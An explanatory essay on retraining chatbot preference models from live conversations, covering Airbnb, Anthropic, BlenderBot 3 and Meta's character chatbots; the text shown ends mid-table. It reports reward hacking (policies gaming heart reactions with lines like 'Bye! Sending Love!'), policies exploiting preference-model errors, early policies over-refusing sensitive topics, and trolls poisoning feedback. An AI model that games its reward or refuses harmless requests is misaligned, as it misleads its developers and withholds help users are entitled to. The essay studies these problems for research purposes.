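# Retraining preference models on live conversations: choosing what to label, what labels cost, and how a model shapes its own training data

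## How a preference model is retrained on live conversations

A preference model, which many papers call a reward model, takes a conversation and a candidate reply and returns a score that should be higher the more people would prefer that reply. Developers train it on comparisons between replies, then use its scores to train the model that writes the replies, which researchers call the policy. The comparisons may come from contractors who work through prepared prompts, or from deployment data, the logged conversations between real users and a released model. Training on deployment data creates a loop. In each round, a released policy produces conversations, people or programs judge some of them, and developers retrain the preference model on those judgements and use its scores to train the next policy, which produces the conversations for the next round.

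Retraining happens in rounds because a chatbot does not normally change while people talk to it. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, developers freeze a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) at release, so praise from a user does not change the model. For now this is a safeguard, because if every piece of feedback altered the weights, malicious users could push a model toward racist replies, and well-meaning ones could make it lose its earlier training.

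### One support case, once round the loop

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb's support desk. When a guest asks, for example, who will pay for a hotel because the host cancelled the night before arrival, a language model looks up the relevant policies and drafts two replies. A human support agent sees both in random order, marks which is better and by how much, records whether they would use it, and flags any policy that the drafts missed. Forty agents labelled more than 5,000 cases this way during their ordinary work, at about 11 cases a day each.

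The system logs the guest's case with both drafts and the agent's verdict, and the logged examples are then filtered. At Airbnb, a second language model checked, among other things, whether the agent's label matched what the agent then wrote to the customer, and the company dropped 34.5% of the examples before training the reply model. Filtering improved citations of the right policy but made no statistically significant difference to helpfulness. Services that label conversations after the fact also have to filter them before labeling, to protect privacy. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how identifying details and unsafe material are removed from conversations with Meta's character chatbots before any annotator sees them.

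Meta logs millions of conversations but can label only a small part of them, so it needs a selection rule to decide which ones to label. The rule determines whose problems the next model is trained on. It removes near-duplicates and limits any one character to 3% of the sample.

The label can come from a support agent, a contractor, another model or the user. A user who presses thumbs-down gives explicit feedback, a deliberate judgement. When a user rephrases the question or leaves, developers can infer a judgement from the behaviour, which is called implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is easier to interpret but very scarce. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports heart reactions on about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. The paper classes hearts as implicit signals, but they belong with the explicit kind because a user has to hold a finger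 on the message and choose one. Asking users for feedback more often can disrupt the conversation, as *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) points out.

Testing after retraining should not rely on the preference model alone. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises developers to look for replies with unusually high scores and weak independent support, and to check the policy on tests that were not used in its training. In Airbnb's comparison, people preferred the retrained model's replies 60% of the time and the old model's 33%. Meta also runs an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions. Typically, a tenth of traffic gets the new model and another tenth gets the current one for a week, and then the winner is released to everyone. Airbnb's pilot cut the time per update to weeks, from three months under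 an older process in which labelling was done in spreadsheets, away from live work.

### From a choice to a score

The agent's verdict on the guest's case is a preference pair: two replies to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. It contains no score. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, give the usual reason for collecting labels in this form, which is that people struggle to give reliable absolute marks and find it easier to choose between two options. To get from choices to scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that each reply has a hidden score r, and that the chance of someone preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference:

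P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, including the whole conversation so far, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give one half. Training adjusts the preference model to make the following loss as small as possible on average over all labelled pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

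Suppose draft A, with instructions for the guest on claiming the hotel bill, scores 2.0, and draft B, with an apology and a link to a general help page, scores 0.5. The difference of 1.5 gives a predicted chance of about 82% that the agent picks A. If the agent picks A, the loss is 0.20 and training barely changes the scores. If the agent picks B, the loss is 1.70 and the gradient on each score is four and a half times as large.

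The formula has two weaknesses. First, the loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so a score of 2.0 in one conversation isn't necessarily comparable with a 2.0 in another. Nie and colleagues found that longer conversations got systematically lower scores. Second, 82% can mean that everybody mildly prefers A, or that roughly one user in five wants something else. The model can't represent the difference because it has a single scale. Dong and colleagues concede that the model may not capture the complexity of human preference but defend it as a useful approximation, which seems fair given how widely it has worked.

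### From a score to a new policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes replies to a stock of prompts, the preference model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less so. No person reads these replies. That is what makes the method economical, because a few thousand labels can steer training on any number of new replies, and it is also where the trouble starts. If training pushes hard enough, the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation. Developers therefore subtract a penalty:

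training reward = r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, reference)

The reference is usually the policy as it stood before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Dong and colleagues give the ideal solution, which multiplies the reference's probability for each reply by e^(r/β) and rescales the results. With β at 1, draft A's lead of 1.5 multiplies its odds against draft B by about 4.5. With β at 0.1, the same lead multiplies them by more than three million, so the result depends almost entirely on the preference model being right. The penalty helps because it keeps the policy's replies close to the kind that humans labeled for the preference model.

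Some loops leave the preference model out of this step. Airbnb's loop fine-tunes the reply model directly on the pairs and uses a preference model only to grade the results. The best-known method of this kind, direct preference optimisation, keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces the preference model's score with β times the logarithm of the ratio of the reply's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. This takes less compute and is more stable than training against a preference model, but in its basic form it trains only on labelled replies.

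Other developers keep a scoring model but train it on a user signal instead of comparisons. Han and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether a reply would get a heart. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) lists more variants, including models of user satisfaction and methods that use a user's comment directly to update the policy. Developers can test a separate preference model on fresh human comparisons before training any policy on it, but a heart predictor can predict hearts accurately in every test and still reward the wrong thing. Han and colleagues' most strongly optimised policy raised heart reactions by 28% in a live test, and they warn that such training can produce closing lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", an example of reward hacking, in which a policy gets a high score through a flaw in how developers compute it.

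### Why the old preference model stops working

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes two distribution shifts that affect a preference model. The model is trained on prompts from one distribution and replies from an old policy, then used on prompts from another distribution and replies from a new policy. The two shifts need different remedies. The KL penalty limits only the change in replies, so it doesn't help when a guest asks about a type of booking that didn't exist when the agents made their labels.

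*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that when a policy's replies change, collecting more labels on the old replies does not solve the problem. A preference model cannot match human judgement everywhere, so training finds the best fit on the old policy's replies. In general that is not the best fit on the new policy's replies, even with unlimited data. The paper's method reuses the old pairs but gives more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to write. It needs no new labels, and it beat standard training on a summarisation task and a chatbot task. But the prompts cancel out of the weighting formula, so the method does not correct for new kinds of request. It also works less well when the policy has moved a long way, which does happen. Dong and colleagues quote a figure from Anthropic's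 2022 work in which the trained policy made its replies, on average, more than e^25 (about 70 billion) times likelier than the starting model did. After a change that large, almost all the old pairs would get negligible weight.

So developers collect new on-policy data, meaning data produced by the version of the model now in training or, failing that, by the latest release. Figures from Meta suggest how quickly old labels become outdated. Nie and colleagues trained a preference model on comparisons collected up to late September 2024. It agreed with 72.5% of the human choices in the September batch but only 57.2% in the October batch, less than a month later, where guessing would get 50%. On comparisons from live chats between annotators and the chatbot, agreement fell from 60.8% to 50.3%. A version retrained on everything up to the end of December was right on about 74% of the logged-conversation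 pairs in every batch. The annotation guidelines hardly changed, so new replies and new prompts are more likely causes of the drop, though the figures cannot separate the two. Old annotations can still be useful, however. At Airbnb, retraining on a mix of old and new annotations gave better document retrieval than retraining on new ones alone, even on recent cases.

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) that AI labs waste most of what they could learn from deployment. He estimates that 30–50% of a lab's computing goes into serving users and that almost none of this work improves the model, although labs can only find out from deployment what people use the model for and where it fails. This is too strong for preference data, which Meta and Airbnb do collect. His better point is that updating weights takes so many examples that the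 successful systems all learn one thing from everybody. Cursor's code-completion model, for example, learns which suggested edits programmers accept from over 400 million requests a day. A preference model also pools its labels, so it can learn that guests like a direct answer about money, but can hardly learn how one particular hotel runs its front desk.

### How a model shapes its own future data

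On-policy data fixes staleness, but it also lets the model being trained influence its own training data, most directly by writing the replies that people compare. If both drafts to the guest omit the rule on hotel costs, the agent's label records only which draft reads better. This is why Airbnb asks agents to name missing policies and Meta has annotators rewrite poor replies. Both practices add material that the model did not produce.

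The policy also writes the earlier turns of a conversation, which become part of later prompts. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use the example of a mathematics tutor that makes a small slip in its first turn. The pupil is confused and objects. Logs of good tutoring never contained this situation, so the tutor has had no practice at recovering from it. They prove an upper bound on the gap in total reward between the policy that wrote the logs and the new one, and this bound grows with the square of the conversation's length. With the same small deviation at each turn, going from ten turns to twenty raises the bound almost fourfold, though real losses may be much smaller.

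Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text the preference model read, so that it could not reward emoji use. The policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the policy imitating earlier turns in its prompts. A habit can evidently pass from one version of the policy to the next through logged conversations, even when the preference model does not reward it.

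The training data also depends on which users stay to give feedback. Han and colleagues found that users who gave a larger share of hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week (the odds rose 8% for every ten percentage points), while thumbs-down ratings were associated with leaving. This correlation does not prove that better replies kept anyone. But a guest who gives up on the support chat provides no labels the next month, so the remaining users' tastes count for more. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) describes an optimistic case in which a better model attracts more users and so gets richer feedback, but the same mechanism would also favor a model that merely suits the people who already like it.

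Finally, using a model may change what people like. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers found that people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. Because asking people straight after the conversation might capture only a passing mood, the researchers followed up with a month-long experiment run with OpenAI. By contrast, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that people at first liked an AI that sought a relationship with them, but that the appeal wore off over a month. Short-term preferences like those used in training therefore overstated long-term approval. If either effect is common in ordinary use, a label can go out of date even when the prompts and replies stay the same, and neither the penalty nor the reweighting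 of old pairs would correct for that.

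## The first published retraining loops: Anthropic and Meta, 2022–2023

Anthropic and Meta published some of the first detailed accounts of retraining a chatbot on people's conversations with it. Anthropic paid people to talk to its newest models and updated those models about once a week. Meta put a chatbot on a public website and asked visitors to rate its messages. The models are long out of date, but both companies were unusually open about what went wrong, and later experiments have tested several of their choices.

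### Anthropic's weekly updates

Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, held open-ended chats with Anthropic's models. At each of the model's turns, a worker saw two replies, picked the more helpful one and continued from it, so a conversation gave about four comparisons. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) selected workers for their writing and did not check their labels, assuming that people who have interesting conversations also judge replies well. They found little support for this assumption. When Anthropic's researchers later labelled a sample themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, and workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. When the researchers drew up their list of regular workers, roughly twenty prolific workers had produced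 about 80% of the data, so the preference model was learning mostly from the preferences of a very small group.

In separate red-teaming chats, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of each pair. The project produced three datasets, which differ mainly in what generated the replies.

| Dataset | What wrote the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
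|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The initial language model, before any preference training | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection-sampled | The initial model, with a preference model picking the best of several drafts (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Policies trained by reinforcement learning, refreshed about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | None |

The initial model seldom wrote an excellent reply, so the base dataset contained few comparisons between two good ones. A preference model trained on it could distinguish decent replies from bad ones but had little basis for ranking two good ones. Reinforcement learning then pushed the policy toward high-scoring replies, the kind for which the preference model had the least training data.

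Bai and colleagues measured how much a policy exploits errors in its preference model by splitting their data in half and training a preference model on each half. They trained a policy against the first model and used the second only to check the scores. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second, which means the policy had begun to exploit errors peculiar to the first. The test probably understates the problem because it misses any error that both halves share, such as a preference among workers for responses with broken links.

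To address this, they had the best current policy write the replies that workers compared. Each round, they retrained the preference model on both the old and new comparisons. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's replies more alike, which would have made the comparisons less informative, so they used several versions of the policy at once. The later comparisons were harder to predict. The final preference model, trained on all three datasets, picked the worker's choice 74% of the time on held-out base data, 70% on rejection-sampled data and 67% on online data.

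Workers clearly preferred the policy trained with online data to one trained without it, but the first policy also had about 20% more data and better training settings. To control for these differences, Bai and colleagues trained one policy on the 44,000 base comparisons and another on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three datasets, keeping the settings and the total number of comparisons the same. Workers preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

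This is good evidence that the source of the comparisons matters, not only their number. It is weaker evidence for weekly updating, because a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which needs a preference model but no repeated rounds of reinforcement learning. Most of the gain might have come from that third. Separating the two effects would require comparing equal amounts of rejection-sampled and online data. The two runs also used different prompts for reinforcement learning, drawn partly from each policy's own dataset, and Bai and colleagues suspect that their workers got better as the project went on.

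Fresh data did not eliminate overoptimisation either. The online policies improved during training, but workers' choices between successive versions did not match what the scores predicted. The researchers attribute a significant part of the mismatch to distribution shift.

The red-teaming data caused a different problem. Because workers chose the more harmful reply and the conversation continued from it, these chats grew steadily more harmful. They gave the preference model many examples of what to avoid and almost none of a thoughtful reply to someone several turns into a harmful request. A flat refusal was enough to score well. Some early policies gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and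 they planned to have workers choose the best reply in future red-teaming. The weekly loop could not have fixed it, since the online dataset contained no red-teaming comparisons.

### BlenderBot 3 and its hostile visitors

In August 2022 Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, to adults in the United States because it wanted conversations with people who had not been hired to have them. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how visitors agreed to terms that allowed Meta to release their conversations for research, though they could untick a box to keep a conversation private. They could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down they chose a reason from a menu, and the chatbot apologised and sometimes asked what it should have said. Meta planned to retrain the model on this feedback in large batches.

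The follow-up a year later, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), analysed about 228,000 conversations from the first three and a half months. Visitors reacted to about 4.5% of the chatbot's messages, far above the 0.1% that Han and colleagues reported for hearts on Meta AI. A banner on the page told visitors that their feedback could improve the system, which may have raised the rate.

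To check how well the reactions tracked message quality, Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge a sample of the same messages. The workers rated 90% of the liked messages as good, but also 82% of those with no reaction, so a thumbs-up added little information. A thumbs-down added much more, since the workers rated as good only 38% of the messages that visitors had marked off-topic and 53% of those marked nonsensical. Even so, a developer who treated every thumbs-down as a bad reply would often be wrong by the workers' standard.

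Some visitors were not trying to help. In about a quarter of the conversations, Meta's safety classifier, a program that labels messages safe or unsafe, flagged more than 5% of the messages. In these conversations, crowdworkers rated fewer than half of the visitors' messages good, and 2.4% of the chatbot's messages were inappropriate, compared with 0.6% elsewhere. After the launch, many visitors wanted to talk about divisive politics, or about Meta and its chief executive. A small advertising test before the launch had drawn far less of this, and Xu and colleagues connect the difference to press and social media coverage. The amount of hostile training data thus depended partly on publicity.

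During a conversation, the defence was simple. If the classifier flagged a visitor's message or the chatbot's draft reply, the chatbot changed the subject. Deciding what to learn from these visitors afterwards was harder, because a hostile user can write something abusive and then label it acceptable. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, proposed judging each user's record as a whole. Their method works as follows:

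1. Split the training examples into several parts. For each part, train a classifier on the others and have it predict the labels.
2. For each user, count how often the prediction disagrees with the label the user gave.
3. Drop everything from users whose rate of disagreement exceeds a threshold.
4. For the remaining users, drop only the individual examples where the two disagree.

Ju and colleagues tested this on a small artificial benchmark of safe and unsafe messages, in which half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. A classifier trained on all the data misclassified 31% of clean test messages. Removing suspicious examples one at a time reduced this to 19%, and the combined method reduced it to 12%. With no trolls present, the error rate was 5% with the combined method and 4% without it. On real BlenderBot 3 conversations, methods that assessed each user as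 a whole also detected trolls better.

The method did badly against one kind of troll, who wrote nothing but subtly abusive messages and labelled them all safe. Training on everything gave 21% errors, compared with 28% for the combined method and 38% for dropping whole users without the second filter, even though that filter dropped only data from trolls. Such filters also have a drawback that the benchmark could not measure, because every message in it had a correct label and questions of taste often don't. A user who sincerely prefers blunt answers in a population that likes gentle ones will repeatedly disagree with the classifier, and the filter cannot distinguish that user from a troll.

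### What Meta got from the feedback

Xu and colleagues used the reactions to train a classifier that marks single messages good or bad. It served the same purpose as a preference model but wasn't trained on comparisons between replies. Trained on about 94,000 visitor reactions, it was right 80.7% of the time, and filtering out unreliable users raised this to 82.0%. Training on about 23,000 crowdworker labels gave 88.8%, and adding the filtered reactions to those labels gave 89.2%. Using a quarter as many labels from paid crowdworkers therefore improved accuracy far more than filtering the reactions did. However, the test favoured the crowdworker labels because its correct answers were those on which three crowdworkers agreed, and visitors may have wanted something else.

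The thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions were too scarce to train the chatbot on directly. In trials with a smaller version of the chatbot, training on the reactions alone did not improve it significantly. Using the classifier to label every message in the logs worked much better. Xu and colleagues then trained the full-size chatbot to imitate its good messages and to lower the probability of its bad ones.

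They did this three times and called the result BlenderBot 3x. Crowdworkers rated 85.3% of the original chatbot's replies good, and 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after the successive rounds. In the second round of the smaller trial, the retrained model wrote new replies for the classifier to label, with no new reactions from users. The full-size model followed the same approach, so these were not full rounds of deployment. Before the second round, Xu and colleagues noticed that the classifier missed some poor replies, including ones with repeated phrases or missing punctuation, and added hand-written rules to catch them. A loop that relies on automatic labels needs someone to keep checking for such errors, because the labels themselves don't reveal them.

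When Meta put BlenderBot 3x on the public site, visitors liked 3.47% of its messages, up from 2.12%, and disliked 1.40%, down from 1.63%. The test covered only 957 conversations. However, visitors marked slightly more messages nonsensical or repetitive than before, while crowdworkers found fewer of both. With so few reactions, this could be chance, or it could be a sign that the chatbot had learned what crowdworkers like.

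General ratings did little for safety. In the trials with the smaller chatbot, training on good and bad labels lowered the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations from 64% to 60%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the classifier was judging too many other qualities at once. Safety improved when they added examples of how to decline, matched to the topic, and examples that discouraged the model from declining in harmless conversations. With both, over 99% of replies were safe even in the most hostile conversations, and overall quality barely suffered.

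### Llama 2 and the choice between old labels and new ones

Meta relied on paid annotators for the chat version of Llama 2, which it released in July 2023. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe collecting preference comparisons in weekly batches and training successive versions of the chat model as the comparisons accumulated. They refreshed the preference model because of distribution shift, collecting comparisons on the latest version of the chat model before training the next. Meta later ran a similar loop on real user traffic through fifteen versions of its character chatbots.

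Bai and colleagues kept their old comparisons. This is cheap, because the company has already paid for the labels, and feedback on one model can also help improve others. Shuster and colleagues found that feedback collected on chatbots with 3 billion parameters helped to improve one with 175 billion. But outdated comparisons may reduce the influence of the ones that matter now.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this choice directly in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds of the loop many times over, using a larger model in place of human labellers, who would have been far too expensive. In each round, a policy with 410 million parameters wrote two replies to each of 1,000 instructions, and a "gold" preference model with 7 billion parameters picked the better one. They trained a preference model with 70 million parameters on these choices, and trained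 the next policy against the small model's scores. The gold model then scored the new policy's replies to 2,000 unseen instructions, which showed whether the policy had improved or had only learned to get high scores from the small model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), an earlier study with the same kind of setup, explains the difference in size: human preferences are too complex for any preference model to capture fully, and a small model likewise cannot fully reproduce a large one.

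Wolf and colleagues compared training the preference model on the newest comparisons only, on all the comparisons so far, and on a sample from all rounds that was no larger than a single round's data. Training on all the comparisons gave the best policies. All three methods prevented the collapse seen in the first round, when the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point.

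Most of the benefit of pooling in Wolf and colleagues' experiment probably came from having more comparisons. By the fourth round the pooled preference model had four times as much data as the others, and more data reduces overoptimisation whatever its age. The sample from all rounds gives a fairer test of whether old comparisons are useful in themselves, because it was the same size as the newest-only set, and it did slightly better. In Bai and colleagues' controlled comparison, a mixture of early and late data beat the same amount of early data. Together, the two results favour a mixture of ages. The drawback of pooling is that training the preference model takes more computing time with every round.

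It might be cheaper to keep the old preference models and discard the old data. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the preference models so far, taking the lowest of those scores, and averaging the models' weights into a single model. With the smallest preference models, the averaging methods did about as well as the latest preference model alone, and worse than pooling the data. With preference models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest both worked much better, and came close to pooling by the fourth round. Production preference models are far larger, so the poor results at the smallest size are not a strong reason to rule these methods out.

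The choice of starting policy for each round mattered more. A developer can start from the original model or continue from the last policy, which keeps the earlier training along with its mistakes. In the experiment, policies carried over from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted from the original model, with preference data sampled in the same way, improved every round. One cause is that prolonged training had made the carried-over policy's replies too uniform, which left little variety for later rounds. The KL penalty also gave less protection, because it measured each round's change from a starting policy that had already drifted from the original model.

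Wolf and colleagues also tried starting from a blend of the last policy's weights and the weights that policy had started from. Results improved steadily, but blending could not recover the runs that had gone most badly wrong. Restarting from the original model was the safest choice, though it discards anything the last policy had learned that the preference data cannot teach again. Bai and colleagues had already combined pooled data with a fresh start each round, so the experiment supports Anthropic's 2022 method.

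For most methods, the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. These figures depend on how far training moved the policy from its starting point. Wolf and colleagues set the KL penalty so low that a policy 200 units away lost only 0.02 points of reward. The first-round collapse came beyond that distance, whereas Bai and colleagues report that their policies typically stayed within 100 units. Distances in such different models are only roughly comparable, but a team that stops training earlier would probably see less damage in the first round and therefore less benefit from later ones.

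The simulated judge makes the loop look easier than it is. It always labels the same pair of replies the same way, while Anthropic's researchers and workers often disagreed about which reply was better. It also scores the final policy, so if it favours long or confident replies, a policy that learns to exploit that bias counts as a real improvement. Its preferences stay fixed from round one to round four, which favours pooling labels across rounds, whereas real labels can become wrong over time. For example, if Airbnb changed its rules on hotel costs between two rounds, pooled comparisons from before the change would still reward drafts that quote the old rules.

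## Meta's character chatbots: fifteen versions trained on user traffic

For about nine months, Meta repeatedly retrained its character chatbots on real user traffic. Unlike in Wolf and colleagues' simulation, people's requests and tastes could change between rounds. Meta (2024) announced AI Studio on 29 July to let people in the United States create AI characters, such as a cookery adviser or a talking stress ball, and share them on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and the web. Meta stopped letting people create or edit characters in August 2026, but existing ones still run.

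Nie and colleagues document fifteen versions of the language model behind these characters, dated March 2024 to March 2025. Meta developed the first seven before the launch, relying mostly on internal testing, and released the other eight to the public at intervals of three to six weeks.

The goal throughout was engagement, which Meta measured in two ways:

breadth = average over all users of (days on which the user chatted ÷ days in the test)

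depth = total activity ÷ number of users who chatted at all

Activity here means something like the number of messages sent. Someone who chats on two days of a seven-day test contributes 2/7 to breadth. Depth leaves out people who never chat, so it can rise simply because light users stay away, or fall because a new version attracts more of them. Reading the two figures together is safer.

### From logged chats to labelled pairs

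After the privacy and safety filters run, a language model turns each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. Meta clusters the embeddings and drops prompts that are very close to each other. The most common requests have the most near-duplicates, so this step alone would leave them underrepresented. Meta therefore resamples the conversations so that language, region, length and the user's purpose match either real traffic or a target set by the team. Besides the 3% cap on any one character, the team requires at least 10% of the sample to be first turns, because a poor opening reply makes a bad first impression.

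Annotators then judge replies in one of two ways. In static annotation, they read a logged conversation and judge the last reply. In interactive annotation, they chat with a character and judge each reply as it comes. They may pick the more engaging of two replies, answer questions about quality or rewrite a bad reply. The questions always include whether the reply refuses a harmless request and whether it repeats a stock pattern. In separate chats, annotators mildly provoke a character to see whether it keeps to the personality its creator gave it. Before training, Meta also filters the pairs by how much the two replies differ in length and number of emojis. Otherwise the preference model could learn mainly to prefer longer replies.

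Meta trains two kinds of preference model on these pairs, both with 70 billion parameters. The pointwise model gives each reply its own score, using the Bradley–Terry loss. The pairwise model takes both replies as input and predicts which one people would prefer. Reinforcement learning uses the pointwise scores. Meta uses both models to grade new versions of the chatbot, hoping that a trick that raises one model's scores will not raise the other's.

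### One label or three?

Nie and colleagues do not publish a price per label, but they tested how many labels each pair needs, which is a large part of the cost. Three annotators independently judged each pair in a set taken from user traffic. The researchers then trained preference models on three versions of the data: only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, every label including the conflicting ones, and one randomly chosen label per pair.

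On test pairs with unanimous labels, the pointwise model's accuracy was 70.9%, 70.6% and 71.0% respectively, compared with 66.8% without this training. The pairwise model did slightly better, at 72–73%, again with little difference between the three. So money spent on getting three opinions on every training pair would be mostly wasted.

The extra opinions were essential for testing. On test pairs with a single random label, the pointwise model scored 59% before training and 59–60% afterwards, so the improvement barely showed. This is partly because annotators disagree. If two out of three prefer reply A, even a model that always picks A will match a randomly drawn label only two-thirds of the time.

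A cheap arrangement would therefore be one label for each training pair and three for each test pair. But unanimous pairs tend to have an obvious winner, so a test that includes only those can't show how the model handles pairs people disagree on. Some of those disagreements may arise because different groups of users want different things. Nie and colleagues also warn that the result may not hold for factual tasks, where a conflicting label is more likely to be a mistake than a difference in taste.

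### How fast the preference models aged

Meta retrained its preference model on each new batch of comparisons together with all the earlier ones. For each batch, the results below give the accuracy of the model trained just before the batch arrived and of the next model, whose training data included it.

| New batch | Logged chats, before retraining | Logged chats, after | Live annotator chats, before retraining | Live annotator chats, after |
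|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2024 | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| 18 November 2024 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| 29 December 2024 | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

A preference model only about a month out of date did little better than chance on live chats. Nie and colleagues attribute the especially poor result there to how changeable interactive conversation is.

But the decline looks sudden rather than gradual. On logged chats, the September model's accuracy dropped at the first batch it hadn't seen and then roughly levelled off: it was right on 57.2% of the October pairs, 55.8% of the November pairs and 57.5% of the December pairs. If users and replies had drifted steadily, it should have got worse every month. Perhaps each batch has peculiarities, such as its mix of annotators, characters and chatbot versions, that a preference model learns only by training on part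 of that batch.

How Meta divided each batch into training and test pairs therefore matters, but Nie and colleagues do not explain this for these results. They say only that they generally keep training and test conversations separate in offline evaluation. This rules out the most basic kind of leak, but test pairs could still share annotators and reply-writing models with the training pairs.

In the annotator experiment, training on part of a dataset raised accuracy on the rest by at most six percentage points, and by much less when each test pair had a single label. Retraining on a new batch, by contrast, raised accuracy by 12 to 17 points. The annotator experiment used only a subset of pairs, which could explain some of the difference. But part of the jump after retraining probably comes from the model learning features specific to the batch rather than from a change in what people like.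 If so, the lower figures are the better guide to how a preference model performs in use, because the replies the policy writes during training belong to no batch.

### Training on the latest traffic

Each training run starts from Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.1, not from the previous character model. This is close to the restart that Wolf and colleagues found safest. Training then has four stages:

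1. For each prompt from recent traffic, a candidate model writes several replies. The preference model picks the best, and Meta keeps it if its score is above a threshold. Some candidates have 405 billion parameters. Meta considers them too inefficient to deploy, but their replies can still teach the smaller model.
2. The policy learns to imitate the chosen replies, along with safety examples, examples of known failures and Llama's original training data.
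3. A small amount of direct preference optimisation serves as a quick patch for urgent safety and style problems.
4. Reinforcement learning raises the preference model's score further.

The single threshold in the first stage is questionable. Long conversations tend to score lower, so it would discard them more often than short ones, even though they come from some of the product's keenest users.

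In the reinforcement learning stage, the conversation so far is fixed and the policy writes only the next reply. Nie and colleagues tested whether it matters which version of the chatbot wrote the earlier replies. They trained the same starting model once on prompts from the latest version's traffic and once on prompts from older versions' traffic, then compared the two resulting models in an A/B test. The newer prompts raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. That gain in depth is larger than the whole gain from five of the eight public releases. The result is good evidence that fresh data helps, because it comes from users' behaviour and doesn't depend on how anyone split a test set. However, a newer model wrote the chatbot's side of the newer conversations and users wrote their side more recently, and the test cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

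Meta also changed the learning algorithm from an online form of direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of replies, to GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO samples a group of replies to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. The change raised breadth by 1.5% in an A/B test, probably because GRPO uses the scores of all the replies.

Meta also had to choose which prompts to train the model on. The usual approach is to pick those with the lowest average scores, on the assumption that the model finds them hard. Because the scores depended on the length of the conversation, this approach selected romantic and other role-play prompts four times as often as it should have. Training on that selection would have unintentionally pushed the next version towards romance.

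The team instead has the model write several replies to each prompt and gives priority to prompts whose replies vary most in score. Suppose four replies in a long role-play score −3.1, −3.0, −3.0 and −2.9, while four replies to a user who wants cheering up score 2.0, 1.5, 0.1 and −1.2. Choosing the prompt with the lowest average would select the role-play, but its replies are about equally good, so there is little to learn from comparing them. The team's method selects the other prompt, where the model sometimes does well and sometimes badly, because its scores have a variance of 1.57, compared with 0.005 for the role-play.

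This suits GRPO, which learns from differences between replies to the same prompt. But scores may also vary widely because the preference model is erratic on that kind of prompt. The rule would then concentrate training where the scores are least reliable. Nie and colleagues report no A/B test of the rule on its own, so we don't know how much it helped.

### Version 12

The results of the eight public releases are below. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the pointwise preference model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. The figures in brackets are approximate 95% margins of error.

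| Version | Released | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.5) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | September 2024 | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.6) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | September 2024 | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | October 2024 | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
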